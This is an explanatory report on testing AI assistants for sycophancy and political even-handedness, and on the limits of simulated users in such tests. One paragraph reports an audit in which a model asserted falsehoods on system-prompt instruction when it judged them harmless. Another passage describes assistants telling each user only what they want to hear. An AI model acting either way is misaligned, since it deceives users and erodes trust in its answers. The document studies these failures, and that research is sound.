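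These scores cover the whole document and do not measure sycophancy separately. The test averaged fewer than three prompts for each part, too few to detect an 8-point identity gap. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and note that the prompts are simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a more specific test, for political bias. The company commits to treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, across 150 topics. An AI grader checks whether the model gives both prompts in a pair comparable help, whether it acknowledges other views and whether it refuses to answer.

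Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, where the model had previously treated the two sides less equally.

An assistant can score highly on this test and still be sycophantic. If Nora asks for the case for gun control and Carl asks for the case against it, the assistant can write both equally well while each of them reads only what they wanted to hear. The check for other perspectives partly covers this, but a higher score on that check is not always better when the facts are settled. The test compares requests from different political perspectives, whereas the three-profile test keeps the request the same and changes the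 user.

Anthropic's broader audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed another in simulated situations. The company warns that these situations may not unfold as real ones would and that most were in English. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt told the model to assert something false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A model can therefore become more politically even-handed while getting worse on a related kind of honesty. Anthropic's alignment assessment of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, covered sycophancy.

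Researchers at Meta have released the code for their sycophancy study, which others can use to test AI companies' models. But releasing it does not commit Meta to meeting any standard in its products.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

A developer can cheaply run thousands of conversations with simulated users overnight. These conversations are useful for finding out when an assistant changes its answers. It is harder to use them to predict what Nora and Carl would believe afterwards, because the simulated users would have to respond to evidence as people do.

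*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten AI models. The original studies had 8,558 human participants. In one, people read about an American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same information and instructions, then compared how their answers changed across the conditions.

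None of the models closely matched people in any of the studies. GPT-4o mini's answers correlated moderately with people's in the energy study (0.53) but negatively in a study of oil drilling and immigration (−0.26). Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers could not analyse them. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers in all four studies.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models no political persona, so the models had no party to defend. In a study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, the researchers also gave some models demographic descriptions, and they report that the results supported the same conclusion. But they cite work by Dash and others and by Cho and others in which personas biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning.

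Giving a model a political persona may therefore make it sound partisan without making it respond to pressure as partisans do. A simulated Carl who misread every table that favoured gun control would look like a motivated reasoner, but he would be far more biased than the people in Stagnaro and colleagues' study, who were about 9 points less accurate when the right answer was unwelcome. A good simulation would have to reproduce the size of people's bias and how it changes when, for example, they are paid for accuracy.

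Personas can also turn into stereotypes. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models given the persona of a physically disabled person scored an average of 33% lower on reasoning tests than models given an able-bodied persona. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a persona can change a model's apparent ability for reasons unrelated to how real members of the group think.

*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about human motives. The models had particular difficulty with love and belonging, and tended to expect people to be more rational and idealistic than they are. This is a serious weakness in a simulated user, because the wish to belong drives identity-protective belief. A simulated Carl who was too rational would accept good evidence too easily and make an assistant look more effective than it was.

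Invented conversations that seem plausible may still be unlike real ones. Bensal and colleagues invented science chats and asked people to rate how realistic they were. Most raters found 90% of them at least partly realistic, but only 38% received a "very realistic" rating from at least one of four raters, compared with 96% of real chats.

Developers can test the assistant more realistically by using real conversation histories, with people's consent, instead of inventing a typical Republican or Democrat. Jain and colleagues did this with 38 students, who rated how well political explanations reflected their views. About half the time, the students gave different ratings to explanations written with and without their history. However, a small group of students cannot represent all users.

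Before using simulated users to choose between designs, a developer should check whether they reproduce the results of human experiments that were not in the model's training data. The simulated users would need to match how much beliefs changed, whose beliefs changed most, and how much of the change remained weeks later. Until they do, they can help a developer decide which designs to test on people first.
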